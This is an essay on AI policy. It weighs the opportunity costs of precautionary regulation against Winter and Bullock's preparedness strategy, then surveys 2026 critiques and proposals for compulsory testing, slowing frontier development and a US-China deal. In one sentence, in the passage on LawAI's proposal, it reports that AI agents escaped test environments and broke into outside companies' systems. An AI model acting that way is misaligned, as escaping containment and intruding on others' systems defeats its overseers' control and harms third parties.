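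Comparing a programme's benefits only with the money it might waste also leaves out what else the government could have done. Suppose two programmes each cost $1 billion and could each gain $1 trillion, one with a 5% chance of success and the other with an 8% chance. If a government can only manage one and picks the first, it gets back 50 times its cost on average, but that is $30 billion less than the second would return. The regret from choosing the worse programme grows with the stakes. A rich government might be able to afford both, but it can't pass every bill at once, and both programmes may need the same few experts.

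Other people can also use the same argument for policies that Winter and Bullock oppose. A ban on advanced AI research might have a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, but so might the multi-trillion-dollar, government-run "AGI Manhattan Project" that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. If a 5% chance of helping were enough to justify a policy, it would justify both, even though a government can't do both.

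Winter and Bullock reject a ban on the grounds that research would continue in authoritarian countries, that AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them, and that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They also count any loss of innovation as a serious drawback, which rules out many expensive policies. These points are reasonable, but they are about what each policy would do. The size of the stakes is the same for every policy, so it isn't a reason to choose one over another.

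### Replies from both sides

Libertarians worry that an agency with the power to regulate will find reasons to use it. *Law Proofing the Future*, a law journal article from January 2026, predates the essay but raises a similar concern, arguing that the instinct to legislate usually "outruns its justification". Bullock concedes that nobody can promise the new powers won't be abused, but expects AI companies to benefit from having a competent regulator if the public later demands action.

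In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission has handled much of America's technology regulation, and a reader of Bullock's article thought the ruling would make it very difficult to build an expert staff. If so, a government could spend heavily on capacity and lose it after the next election.

Critics on the other side think the strategy doesn't go far enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had supported measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, but by June 2026 he had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they "are not enough". One reason was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI models pose serious cybersecurity risks. Amodei proposed requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block their release, much as aviation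 regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Fifteen months earlier, Clark had listed compulsory testing among actions people might regret.

The proposals became more demanding over the summer. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop the tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the slowdown itself. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers had mixed reactions.

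Slowing AI development is much closer to a high-cost commitment. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right and the danger proves small, a delay could lead to many avoidable deaths. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* calls slowing down the sensible course after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside companies' systems. It proposes that the United States stop restricting China's access to advanced chips if both countries agree to limit the pace of development. Such a deal would have a strategic drawback for the United States, which would probably have to accept China as an equal in AI.

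This doesn't contradict Winter and Bullock, who wrote in April that preparation might stop being enough if serious dangers appeared. But the calls to slow down came only about five months after their essay, before governments had built the capacity to act on them, which Winter and Bullock had said would take years. In August, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American law and policy, was still calling for mandatory incident reporting and a government able to respond to the next incident.

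Even a government that has the capacity must decide when to use it. People who want strict rules may refuse to wait if they don't believe the other side's promise to regulate later. Another LawAI article suggests passing the law now but delaying its effect until AI can make compliance cheap. In its example, a restriction on exporting risky models would take effect only once software could identify those models with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per check. An official would have to certify that such software existed, and the article acknowledges that a government opposed to regulation could delay the certificate.
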